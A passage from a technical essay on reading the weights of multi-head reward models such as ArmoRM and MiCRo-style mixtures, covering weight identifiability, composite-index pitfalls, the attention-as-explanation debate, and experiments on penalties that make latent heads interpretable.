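Each extra pair on the same prompt removes one degree of freedom if its gaps follow a new pattern. Eighteen such pairs would determine the weights if we knew the correct lead for each, but the data only record which response won.

Some freedom in the weights remains however many pairs there are. If two heads have the same gap $d$ on every pair, they contribute $w_1 d + w_2 d = (w_1 + w_2)\,d$, so only the sum of their weights matters. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 fit the pairs as well as 0.1 and 0.3. Training may still produce a lopsided split, because it adjusts each head's output in proportion to the head's current weight. When two identical heads both help, the one that starts with more weight therefore tends to increase its lead. Someone reading the weights might conclude that one head matters more, when the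 difference came from the random starting values.

No two of ArmoRM's heads are exact duplicates, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe some, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, as quite similar. They give no figures for the heads' correlations with verbosity, but heads that have strong positive correlations with verbosity must also correlate with each other. If two heads each have a correlation of 0.9 with verbosity, their correlation with each other is at least 0.62.

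The length correction removes only part of this overlap. Suppose two heads have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.8 with verbosity. After subtracting the part that verbosity predicts, the correlation between them is still 0.72. Nadaf's measurements also suggest a good deal of overlap inside ArmoRM. The directions in its hidden state for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. (These directions aren't necessarily the coefficient lists of the heads with those names.)

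The weighting network tends to give similar weights to prompts with similar hidden states, so thousands of pairs on related prompts jointly limit what the weights can be. ArmoRM's network trained on about a million pairs. Correlation between heads makes their weights harder to estimate, but not impossible. In ordinary linear regression, two predictors with a correlation of 0.94 need about 8.6 times as much data as uncorrelated ones for the same precision. With enough comparisons of varied responses, the data would in principle determine the weights, as long as people's preferences really are a weighted sum of these 19 scores. If they aren't, the best-fitting weights will depend on which responses happened to be in the dataset.

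Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the weights are used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They study agents that take a series of actions, and ask what would remain unknown about the reward even with infinite data. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions fit the data equally well. In their framework, this ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in that use.

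They show that noisy preference comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones. If people always pick the better option, their choices reveal only the order of the options. If they make more mistakes when two options are close, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the rate of disagreement also reveals how far apart the options are. Estimating that gap requires many judgments of the same or very similar comparisons, because a single recorded winner gives little information about its size.

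Skalse and colleagues don't discuss weighted heads, but their test is easy to apply to them. When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, any of them can be used to rank responses like those in the data. But the weights can't be used to find out which quality counts most for a prompt, because the answer differs between sets.

Training a chatbot is a harder case, because the chatbot may start to write responses unlike any in the data. Suppose a new response scores 0.2 higher than another on one of the two heads that always agreed in training, and 0.1 lower on the other. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the two heads together favour the new response by 0.05. With weights of 0.1 and 0.3, they count against it by 0.01. These models were indistinguishable on the training data, but they now disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result in their own setting, where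 a learned reward can become almost entirely unconstrained once the environment responds differently to the agent's actions. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, so it doesn't transfer directly to scoring chatbot responses.

### From the weight to the verdict

Even if the weights were exactly right, the largest one needn't decide which response wins. What counts is each head's contribution contrast:

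| | Weight | Score gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | +0.02 | +0.012 |
| Head B | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.050 |
| Head C | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.038 |

Head A has six times head B's weight, but head B decides the case.

The synonyms example contains only one response, so it doesn't show the model preferring one response over another. The list's raw verbosity score of 0.36, multiplied by a coefficient of −0.109, lowers its total by 0.039. A rival answer with the same verbosity score would lose the same amount. The model card also has code that scores two rivals, but it doesn't print their scores. One is a numbered list of fifteen synonyms with an introduction and a closing sentence, and the other is a refusal to answer. If the numbered list scored 0.3 higher on verbosity than the short list, this would lower its total by 0.033 relative to the short list. A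 lead of 0.16 on code complexity or 0.41 on instruction following would make up the difference.

The negative coefficient is easy to misread in another way. A softmax can't produce negative weights, so −0.109 must come from the correction for length. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and penalties of 0.5 and 0.25, and the network gives verbosity itself no weight at all. If $v$ is the verbosity score, the total is

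$$0.6\,(r_1 - 0.5\,v) + 0.4\,(r_2 - 0.25\,v) = 0.6\,r_1 + 0.4\,r_2 - 0.4\,v$$

Verbosity has an effective coefficient of −0.4, and the three coefficients add up to 0.6 rather than 1, so they are not shares of the weight the model gives each quality.

The verbosity coefficient of −0.4 also doesn't show that this model penalises long answers overall. Suppose a longer response scores 0.1 higher on verbosity and typically also scores 0.05 higher on the first head and 0.025 higher on the second. The two heads then add 0.03 and 0.01 to the total, and the verbosity term subtracts 0.04. Length has no net effect, which is the purpose of the correction. With a coefficient of zero, the model would score longer answers higher.

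The penalties are the same for every prompt, so the coefficient on verbosity changes between prompts only when weight moves between heads with larger and smaller penalties, or when verbosity's own weight changes. The −0.109 for the synonyms request could therefore be a side effect of the large weight on code complexity, so it doesn't show that the network learned to prefer brevity for requests like this one.

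### Equal weights with unequal influence

League tables have the same problem. A university ranking or the United Nations' Human Development Index is a composite indicator, usually a weighted average of several measures, and its publishers tend to present each measure's weight as its importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows that this interpretation can be badly wrong.

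In their example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, and gives each a weight of one third. In the first case, the three measures are unrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the last two, which must be a slip, since the shares of unrelated measures add up to 100%.) Publications mostly determine the ranking because staff differ far more in publications than in the other two measures.

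Putting the measures on the same scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all three now have the same variance, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher on the staff could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publishing, although the formula weights them equally.

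Paruolo and colleagues therefore measure importance by how much the variance of the total $y$ would shrink, on average, if one could hold a measure $x_i$ fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

They applied this to six real indices and found that the weights hardly ever matched the measures' importance. In most cases, because of correlations between the measures, no set of positive weights could have produced the importance the developers intended.

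ArmoRM's weights are easy to misread for two reasons. First, putting every rating on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't give the heads equal variances. The safety labels are all exactly 0 or 1, while ratings on a five-point scale often bunch together in the upper half. The safety head's scores may well vary more as a result, in which case a given weight on safety would affect the ranking more than the same weight on coherence. Second, the heads are correlated, so moving weight between them may change the ranking less than one would expect.

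However, a measure with zero weight still gets a high importance $S_i$ if it is correlated with one that has a large weight. In ArmoRM, most heads correlate with verbosity, so many could have a high $S_i$ whether or not they affected the total. $S_i$ also describes a whole population of responses, so it can't explain the model's preference in a single pair.

Weights do have one precise meaning, which Paruolo and colleagues also point out. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which a gain on one objective offsets a loss on the other. When ArmoRM scores answers to the synonyms request, a gain of 0.01 on code complexity makes up for a loss of 0.025 on instruction following, whatever the response says. The coefficients are enough to establish this trade-off, but they don't show how often responses differ on those two heads.

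### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers have argued at length about whether attention weights can explain a neural network's predictions. Attention lets a network take a weighted average of its representations of the words in a text. Like the weights in ArmoRM, attention weights usually come from a softmax, and many papers had displayed them to show which words led to a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither was reliably true in their main models, which read a text in both directions before weighting the words. The rank correlation between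 attention weights and gradients, one of those other measures, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts.

They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was". With either set, the model gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed that figure by less than a percentage point.

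Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected their argument from alternative weights for two reasons. First, Jain and Wallace's shuffling and automated search had set the weights directly, for each text separately, whereas a real model has to compute the weights for every text with one component, trained together with the rest of the model. Second, the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false, so attention might still provide one of several explanations.

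They proposed a harder test, which is to train a whole second model that makes the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. For each text, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures how far the two models' predictions differ, the second measures how far their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such models did exist. On film reviews, one matched the original's accuracy with substantially different weights. But the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

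The alternative weights were also usually less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested sets of weights in a much simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different weights. So the original weights contained real information about which words matter. On a set of medical records about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

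Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a prediction might have several valid explanations, and that the attention component might never produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in turn, agreed that their results should worry anyone who wants the one true account of how a model reached its prediction. They distinguished a faithful explanation, which describes what the model did, from a plausible one, which only has to make sense to a person.

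*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to find out which words mattered when saliency methods, such as gradients, exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether showing people attention increased their trust in a model and their reliance on it. They looked only at tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and still concluded that it doesn't work as an explanation. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), judged that the debate over attention as an explanation was unlikely to end soon.

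Weighting networks are easier to trace than attention in one respect. After ArmoRM applies its weights, it only adds up the results, so each head's exact contribution is its weight times its score. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in simple models that average the words without mixing them first, with a rank correlation of 0.65 on film reviews. They suspected that attention failed in the larger models because each word's representation already contained information from the rest of the text. ArmoRM has a similar problem because all 19 heads use the same summary of the prompt and response, so a head labelled "code complexity" can respond to anything in that summary.

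Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism also applies to the three-head table above. The table shows that other weights would fit one pair equally well, which is easy to arrange, but not that a trained network would produce such weights consistently across thousands of prompts. Showing that for ArmoRM would require training a second weighting network to reproduce the first one's score gaps with weights as different as possible from the first one's.

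Two of their simpler checks would also be useful. The first is to replace the learned weights with equal ones and see whether accuracy falls. It barely fell on two news datasets, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". A network like MiCRo's, whose weights are already nearly equal, leaves little to explain. The second is to train the same network several times from different random starting values. This would take little compute for ArmoRM, whose weighting network is small enough to train on a single graphics card. If code complexity had the largest weight for the synonyms request every time, it would be worth looking for the reason in the prompt, but if the top head changed from run to run, there would probably be no such reason to find.

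## Experiments on whether the weights follow a recognisable pattern

Wang, Mu and colleagues, whose model had the "cooking" head, ran the most thorough test so far of whether people can recognise a pattern in learned weights. They trained several models that differed only in their training loss. All used the same frozen 3-billion-parameter backbone, design of latent heads and weighting network, and preference pairs. If one model's weights are easier to understand than another's, the loss is probably the reason.

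The experiments compared three losses. Ordinary training uses the mixture loss on its own. MiCRo's loss adds a term that favours equal weights. The third loss adds three penalties, or regularizers, meant to make the weights and heads easier to interpret.

### The three penalties

The first penalty pushes the network to concentrate its weights on each prompt. It is the average routing entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{H(w(x))}{\log K}\right], \qquad H(w) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log w_k$$

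With five heads, the routing entropy is 0 if one head has all the weight, 0.43 if two heads share it equally, and 1 if all five do.

On its own, this penalty has a lazy solution, which is to give all the weight to the same head every time. The second penalty rules that out by rewarding even use of the heads across a batch of prompts. If $\bar w$ is the average of the weights over the batch, then

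$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = -\frac{H(\bar w)}{\log K}$$

Both penalties are low for two prompts with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each prompt uses a single head and their weights average (0.5, 0.5).

The third penalty makes the heads behave differently from each other, and depends on their score gaps $d_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{corr}(d_i, d_j)^2$$

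This is the average squared correlation between two heads' score gaps, so it is lowest when the gaps are uncorrelated. The researchers added the penalties to the mixture loss with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. None of the three penalties depends on topics or any other property of a prompt, so any pattern that appears has to come from the preference data.

### Recovering four known categories

The first experiment required prompts with known categories, so Wang, Mu and colleagues used Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit questions with pairs of replies, in which readers' votes determine the preferred reply. They sorted its forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and trained models with five heads on 36,000 pairs without giving them the categories. They again based each head's label on its 50 highest-weighted validation prompts.

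Three metrics describe the result on 1,497 test pairs:

- Category coverage is the share of the four categories that at least one head's label matches.
- Purity is the share of a head's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its labelled category.
- Expert specialization is a head's accuracy on its labelled category minus the average accuracy of all five heads on that category.

| | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Correlation between heads | Coverage | Purity | Expert specialization |
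|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 70.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.594 | 0.67 | 60.8% | −0.43 |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.42 | 50.3% | 0.24 |
| Three penalties | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 84.8% | 5.56 |

All figures are averages over three training runs. With five heads, a routing entropy of 0.996 means the weights are typically within about 0.02 of 0.20, whatever the prompt. Replacing them with equal weights would seldom change which reply scores higher. An entropy of 0.157 corresponds to a split like 0.93 and 0.07 between two heads.

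Ordinary training gave weights almost as equal as MiCRo's, even though its loss doesn't require equal weights. The mixture loss raises the network's output for head $k$ in proportion to $q_k - w_k$, where $q_k$ is the head's responsibility for the pair. If the heads all give the preferred reply about the same probability, each $q_k$ is about equal to $w_k$, and the weights barely change. Equal weights also give the heads nearly the same training signal on every pair, so the heads stay similar. This is probably why the weights end up nearly equal, although the noise the researchers added to the weighting network during training to prevent collapse may also have contributed.

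With the penalties, the weights look sensible on individual prompts. One Reddit user asked why Norse paganism faded away in the Marvel comics if Thor was on Earth performing miracles. The model put 0.822 of the weight on the fiction head and 0.178 on an academic head, which seems fair for a question about both a comic and the history of religion. For a condo owner whose neighbours had called the police over 300 times, the model put 0.989 on the professional head.

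The labels may be a little too coarse, because two of the five heads were labelled academic but seem to cover different fields. One had a weight of 0.967 on a physics question, and the other had 0.777 on a question about the history of philosophy. The first head also had the 0.123 of "academic" weight on the garlic question, which was about a chemical reaction.

The task may also have been easier than it sounds. The researchers removed two forums because their posts start with prefixes that reveal the source. But the Thor question starts with "[Marvel Comics]", and if most posts in the science fiction forum carry a similar tag, the network could identify the fiction category from the punctuation alone.

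The penalties lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training, or about 40 of the 1,497 test pairs. That is slightly more than ordinary training had gained over a single-score model. The size of the drop is uncertain, because in a separate set of runs the model with no penalties got 70.7% and the model with all three got 69.6%, a difference of only 1.1 points. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to academic and professional prompts, where the best head often doesn't get the most weight. However, their breakdown by category implies an average drop of 4.0 points against a single-score model, while the overall figure beside it is 0.9, so the breakdown must contain an error.

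### High purity with almost no information

Purity can reach 60.8% even though the weights hardly vary, partly because 41% of the test prompts are academic. A head with the academic label would score about 41% even if it ranked prompts at random. The rest arises because purity is calculated by ranking prompts by a head's weight, ignoring the size of the differences. A weight of 0.221 on cooking questions and 0.219 on everything else would therefore give perfect purity.

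The researchers also trained 27 models with different penalty coefficients, and a few of these show the problem clearly. The last column but two in the table below is the entropy of the average weights minus the average entropy of the weights:

$$I = \frac{H(\bar w) - \mathbb{E}_x[H(w(x))]}{\log K}$$

This quantity, the mutual information between the prompt and the choice of head, is 0 if every prompt gets the same weights and 1 if each prompt uses only one head and all heads are used equally often. It can be calculated from the two entropies the researchers report for each model.

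| Coefficients (sparse, balance, diverse) | Routing entropy | Entropy of average weights | Information about the prompt | Purity | Expert specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 74.4% | −1.00 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 54.8% | −0.57 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.897 | 43.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.786 | 85.6% | 5.77 |
| 1, 0.5, 2 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.005 | 92.0% | 1.35 |

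The model with the highest purity of all 27, at 92%, has collapsed and gives nearly all the weight to the same head on every prompt. The tiny weights on its other heads happen to follow the categories. Purity is therefore informative only when read together with the two entropies.

The model with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has very concentrated weights that depend heavily on the prompt, but its purity is about what random ranking would give. Its heads have a correlation of 0.78, so it makes little difference to the loss which head gets a prompt, and the network divides the prompts in some way unrelated to the four categories. The choice of head apparently means nothing in this model, though an auditor who saw one head with 95% of the weight could easily assume it did.

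All three penalties were necessary, and their strengths also mattered. Six of the 27 models used all three and avoided collapse. Their purity ranged from 47% to 86%, with the published setting scoring highest, and their accuracy ranged from 66% to 70%. Their specialization was steadier, between 3.3 and 5.8. Wang, Mu and colleagues report that the same configuration also worked with a different backbone, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but acknowledge that they haven't established how robust the method is across training configurations.

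### A fiction head that is best at almost everything

The researchers also measured each head's accuracy and average weight in every category, for the run with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Each cell gives the head's accuracy when used alone, followed by its average weight.

| Test prompts | Academic head 1 | Academic head 2 | Professional head | Cooking head | Fiction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
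| Academic | 65.8%, 0.36 | 67.6%, 0.26 | 62.4%, 0.10 | 55.9%, 0.04 | 69.5%, 0.24 |
| Professional | 58.9%, 0.11 | 52.3%, 0.07 | 67.5%, 0.55 | 52.3%, 0.02 | 68.8%, 0.25 |
| Cooking | 61.3%, 0.07 | 61.7%, 0.21 | 49.6%, 0.01 | 68.4%, 0.68 | 59.8%, 0.02 |
| Fiction | 63.3%, 0.16 | 56.3%, 0.04 | 66.3%, 0.29 | 46.3%, 0.00 | 68.3%, 0.51 |

The cooking head's name fits its behaviour. It gets most of the weight on cooking questions and is the most accurate head on them, but it does no better than chance on fiction and professional questions.

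The fiction head differs in that it looks more like a good general head that gets extra weight on fiction. It beats both academic heads on academic questions and the professional head on professional ones. The test set has far more academic questions than fiction questions, so 40% of the head's total weight falls on academic prompts and only 33% on fiction. Its label, which comes from its 50 most extreme prompts, doesn't reflect this. An auditor who saw a weight of 0.25 on "fiction" for a legal question might suspect a mistake, even though the network was sensibly giving weight to its best head.

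The specialization score of 5.56 compares a head with the average head, so it can rise because the head is good in its own category or because the others are bad there. The table shows that the second effect is large here. No head gets more than 68.4% in its own category, while a single-score model gets 70.7% over the whole test set. The mixture loss barely trains a head on prompts where it has almost no weight, but the diversity penalty still pushes its scores there away from those of the other heads. This would explain why the cooking head is so poor on fiction. The specialization is real and helps show which head to trust on which prompts, but it doesn't mean that the heads have become experts in the everyday sense.

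### Raising a head's weight by hand

The evidence so far is only correlational. To test the heads more directly, Wang, Mu and colleagues changed the weights and checked how the models' preferences changed. They trained models with ten heads on the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, in which every pair of responses comes with two criteria that favour opposite responses. They added one criterion at a time to the prompt, such as a request for a precise and succinct explanation, and tested the 17 kinds of criteria that occur more than 50 times in the test set.

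For each kind, they chose a target head $k$, set its weight to $w$ and shrank the other weights in proportion:

$$w'_k = w, \qquad w'_j = w_j\,\frac{1-w}{1-w_k} \quad \text{for } j \neq k$$

They first removed the target head by setting $w = 0$ and noted which pairs the remaining heads got wrong. The desired flip rate is the share of those pairs that become right when the target head gets weight $w$. The undesired flip rate is the share of the pairs that were right and become wrong.

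Suppose the other heads together score the wrong response 0.16 higher and the target head scores the right one 0.6 higher. The verdict flips once $0.6w$ exceeds $0.16(1-w)$, when $w$ passes 0.21. At $w = 1$ the other heads have no effect, so the desired flip rate is the target head's accuracy on the pairs that the others got wrong.

A high desired flip rate is weak evidence by itself that a head tracks a quality such as humour or clarity. A head that always agreed with the others would flip nothing, but a head that chose at random would flip half the wrong pairs (and half the right ones). The diversity penalty makes heads disagree, so it should raise flip rates even if no head tracks any such quality.

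The researchers dealt with this by also raising the weight of a random head. In the model with the penalties, this produced many flips in both directions, as expected, while raising the weight of the target head produced many desired flips and few undesired ones. With ordinary training, flips were rare in both directions because the heads were too similar for the weights to matter much. At full weight, the target head in the penalised model corrected over 60% of the wrong pairs. Its average over all weights was 4.5% above the strongest baseline, a statistically significant difference across the 17 kinds of criteria.

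The gap between target heads and random heads is the study's best evidence that a latent head can match a quality of responses, such as clarity, rather than a topic. But the prompts in this experiment named the quality. Most prompts in ordinary preference data don't express a wish for a quality such as humour, so a weighting network can hardly learn to recognise that wish from them.

### Twenty heads on general preference data

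The next experiment used preference-700K, which combines eight public datasets. Wang, Mu and colleagues sampled 36,000 pairs for training and 5,000 for testing, used 20 heads, and doubled the balance coefficient to 1 to prevent collapse. This data had no known categories, so they had a language model read the 20 prompts on which each head had the most weight and describe what those prompts had in common.

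A second language model checked each head's description by judging whether each of 200 test prompts matched it. Half of these prompts came from the tenth where the head had the most weight. Description fidelity is the correlation between these yes-or-no judgments and the head's weights. To measure specialization, the researchers compared each head with the average head on the tenth of prompts where that head had the most weight.

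| | Accuracy | Description fidelity | Expert specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 83.5% | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| MiCRo | 84.7% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Three penalties | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.13 |

The penalties reduce accuracy by one point here. The improvement in fidelity is modest. At a correlation of 0.38, whether a prompt fits the description accounts for about 14% of the variation in the weight, compared with 8% for ordinary training. Like purity, a correlation ignores how large the differences in weight are, which favours the model whose weights hardly vary. The models differ much more clearly in specialization, which is 15 points with the penalties and practically zero with ordinary training.

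The averages hide a lot of variation between heads:

| What the head's top prompts ask for | Description fidelity | Expert specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Solving competition maths problems | 0.42 | 32.0 |
| Legal or procedural advice | 0.33 | 24.3 |
| Writing computer code | 0.45 | 21.5 |
| Software engineering and IT advice | −0.19 | 19.5 |
| Personal advice or recommendations | 0.50 | 6.8 |
| Help with illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities | 0.62 | 3.4 |

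The software engineering head has a negative fidelity, so it tended to get less weight on prompts that fit its description than on other prompts. Its description is wrong, or at best true only of its top 20 prompts, although the head is clearly better than average at something. By contrast, people can predict quite well when the head for illegal and harmful requests will get weight, but on those prompts it is hardly more accurate than the other heads.

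There are also fewer than 20 distinct patterns. Three heads have descriptions about harmful requests, two about questions with false premises, and several more about advice. The weights of two of the harmful-request heads have a correlation of 0.96. An auditor who looked at only one of them would underestimate how much weight the model gives to the group.

The language model that wrote the descriptions saw only prompts, so every description is about a topic, a task or a format, and none is about a quality of the response, such as honesty or tact. A large weight on a "harmful requests" head therefore doesn't show whether the head favours refusals.

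A short description may be incomplete even as an account of the prompts. *RouterInterp* (2026) studies language models in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many experts, and concludes that these experts often respond to several unrelated features. Its automatic descriptions frequently list two unrelated things joined by "or". Reward heads are far fewer and simpler, and nobody has shown that they behave the same way, but a summary of 20 top prompts could easily miss a second use.

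Five people with at least a master's degree in computer science or linguistics also rated the heads. They saw ten top prompts for each of five heads per model, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the prompts belonged together and how well the description fitted them. The penalised model's prompts were rated significantly more coherent than those of every baseline. Its descriptions got higher ratings too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Agreement between the raters was fair to moderate. With 25 ratings per model on each question, the study could only have detected fairly large differences.

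These results seem to depend on both the data and the number of heads. On preference-700K, Wang, Mu and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 heads. Fidelity rose up to 30 heads and then levelled off, while specialization fell steadily. The drop was much sharper on Reddit data. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, the group trained models with the same three penalties on the Reddit pairs and measured how far each head outperformed the others on its highest-weighted prompts. The advantage was 5.1 points with five heads, 2.8 with ten, and within half a point of zero with 20, 30 or 50. With 20 heads, a head was right on only 51% of the pairs where it had the most weight. These models used a diversity coefficient of 1 rather than 2, which may account for some of the difference from the preference-700K results.

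Another likely reason is how winners were chosen in each dataset. Preference-700K mixes pairs in which the winner is the correct solution to a maths problem, the safer reply or the one that an AI judge rated higher, so learning the rule for one kind of prompt can help a head a lot. On Reddit the winner is always the reply with more votes. If this is right, the heads on preference-700K partly reflect which dataset a prompt came from. Wang, Mu and colleagues also say that their patterns partly reflect the makeup of the training data, and that one can't usually predict or guarantee which patterns will appear.

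### Adapting the weights with 50 examples

A model with distinct heads should also be easier to adapt to a particular preference, because the heads can be combined in more ways. To test this, Wang, Mu and colleagues froze the heads of the models trained on preference-700K and retrained the weighting network with MiCRo's Hedge procedure, using 50 RPR pairs for each kind of criterion.

| | Accuracy after adaptation, seven criteria | Gain | Gain, all 17 criteria |
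|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.5% | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| MiCRo | 53.3% | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Three penalties | 72.1% | 25.8 | 17.2 |

The 25.8-point gain is an average over seven of the 17 kinds of criteria, including humour (up 51 points) and linguistic creativity (up 43). On the other ten, the average gain was 11 points, and accuracy on contextual relevance fell by 3 points. Across all 17, the penalised model still gained about three times as much as the other models. With only five examples per criterion, the gain on the first seven was about 14 points.

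The largest gains came where the models started far below 50%. A single-score model picked the more creative response only 19% of the time, because the preferences in its training data generally favoured the other one. The prompts in this test apparently didn't include the criterion. With the criterion in the prompt, a single-score model that Shen and colleagues trained on the same backbone and dataset averages 79% on these seven criteria without adaptation. If users can describe what they want, adding it to the prompt may therefore work better than learning new weights from examples. Adaptation is more useful for preferences that people can't or don't put into words.

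The benefit was also much smaller for users with less unusual tastes. On five simulated users, each a different mixture of ten existing reward models, the penalised model gained 2.5 points and reached 94.1%, but a single-score model already got 92.4%. In another test, the researchers trained chatbots with the adapted reward models, and a language model compared their answers with those of a chatbot trained with the unadapted reward model. The chatbot adapted for creativity won 106 of 200 comparisons on creativity and lost 91, a difference that could easily be chance.

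The adapted weights are harder to explain than the original ones. After adaptation to factual accuracy, the head that gained most was the one for summarising or extracting information from a text, which makes some sense. After adaptation to innovativeness, it was a head for questions with factual errors or absurd premises. Wang, Mu and colleagues find such associations plausible, but one could invent an explanation for almost any pairing. The innovativeness head must have gained weight because it tended to score the innovative response higher, and a description of its prompts doesn't explain why it would.

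ArmoRM, with its 19 labelled heads, gained only 0.6 points on RPR. This small gain can be explained by what the heads measure, without assuming that named heads are useless for personalization. If all 19 heads score one response higher, no set of positive weights can make the other one win. ArmoRM's heads learned from ratings of qualities like correctness, honesty and instruction following, which tend to go together. None learned from ratings of humour or creativity, so there may be no head that scores the funnier answer higher for the weighting network to emphasise.

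The test may also have been poorly suited to ArmoRM. The Hedge procedure was designed for latent heads with a small weighting network, and ArmoRM's network is much larger, so 50 examples may not have been enough to retrain it. The small scale of ArmoRM's scores is a less likely cause, because with the researchers' setting, score gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 on two equally weighted heads would still give the first head a target weight about 150 times the second's.

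ArmoRM can follow a criterion stated in the prompt, since its heads take the prompt as input as well as the response. Shen and colleagues found that it picked the right response 84% of the time on nine kinds of RPR criteria when the prompt included the criterion. The near-zero gain therefore probably reflects how often the heads rank a pair the same way. This is easy to check by counting the RPR pairs on which at least one of the 19 heads scores the right response higher when the criterion is missing. If there are few such pairs, even a perfect weighting network couldn't have done much better.

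## Which signal best explains what a reward head does

The head descriptions in the June 2026 study by Wang, Mu and colleagues were based only on prompts, so they leave out how a head judges responses. Two months later, in *Beyond Routing Weights*, the group tested whether other examples would explain a head better. They compared examples chosen by the largest weight, the largest difference between the head's scores for two responses, and the largest contribution contrast.

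### One preference pair, three signals

For head $k$ and a pair of responses, the contribution contrast and its size are

$$\Delta c_k = w_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_k(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big], \qquad c_k = |\Delta c_k|$$

The sign shows which response the head supports, and the signed values add up to the chosen response's lead. Few neural networks can be broken down this exactly. For example, *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in language models with several layers of experts, replacing one expert can change which experts the later layers use.

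Suppose a user asks how penguins breathe underwater. The chosen response explains that they hold their breath, and the rejected one invents an answer. A head with a weight of 0.6 on this prompt scores the chosen response 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3. The score difference is 0.5, and the contribution contrast is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Each method ranks all the pairs by its signal and keeps the top ones, so what matters is how the penguin question compares with other pairs:

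| Pair | Weight | Score difference | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin question, with a correction and an invented answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Trick question, with two similar corrections | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Birthday poem, with a funny version and a dull one | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

Ranking by weight puts the trick question first, although the head scores the two answers almost equally. Ranking by score difference puts the poem first, although the head has little influence there. Ranking by contribution contrast puts the penguin question first, where the head separates the responses and has enough weight for the difference to matter.

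### From ten pairs to a description

Wang, Mu and colleagues trained models with 20 latent heads on preference-700K and on the Reddit data. For each head, they showed GPT-5 the ten validation pairs with the largest contribution contrast, marking which response got the larger contribution from that head. They asked GPT-5 to state the one pattern that best fitted the pairs. The pattern could be a kind of prompt, a property of the preferred responses, or both.

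The resulting descriptions are quite different from those of the June study. The table below pairs some of them by subject. The descriptions in each row describe different heads, because they come from separately trained models.

| From the prompts with the largest weights | From the pairs with the largest contributions |
|---|---|
| "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" | "Math word problems answered with step-by-step calculations and a boxed final answer" |
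| "requests the generation of computer code or technical scripts" | "Competitive-programming tasks answered with a numbered plan followed by Python code" |
| "asks a question containing a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise" | "Correction of false premises rather than accepting them" |

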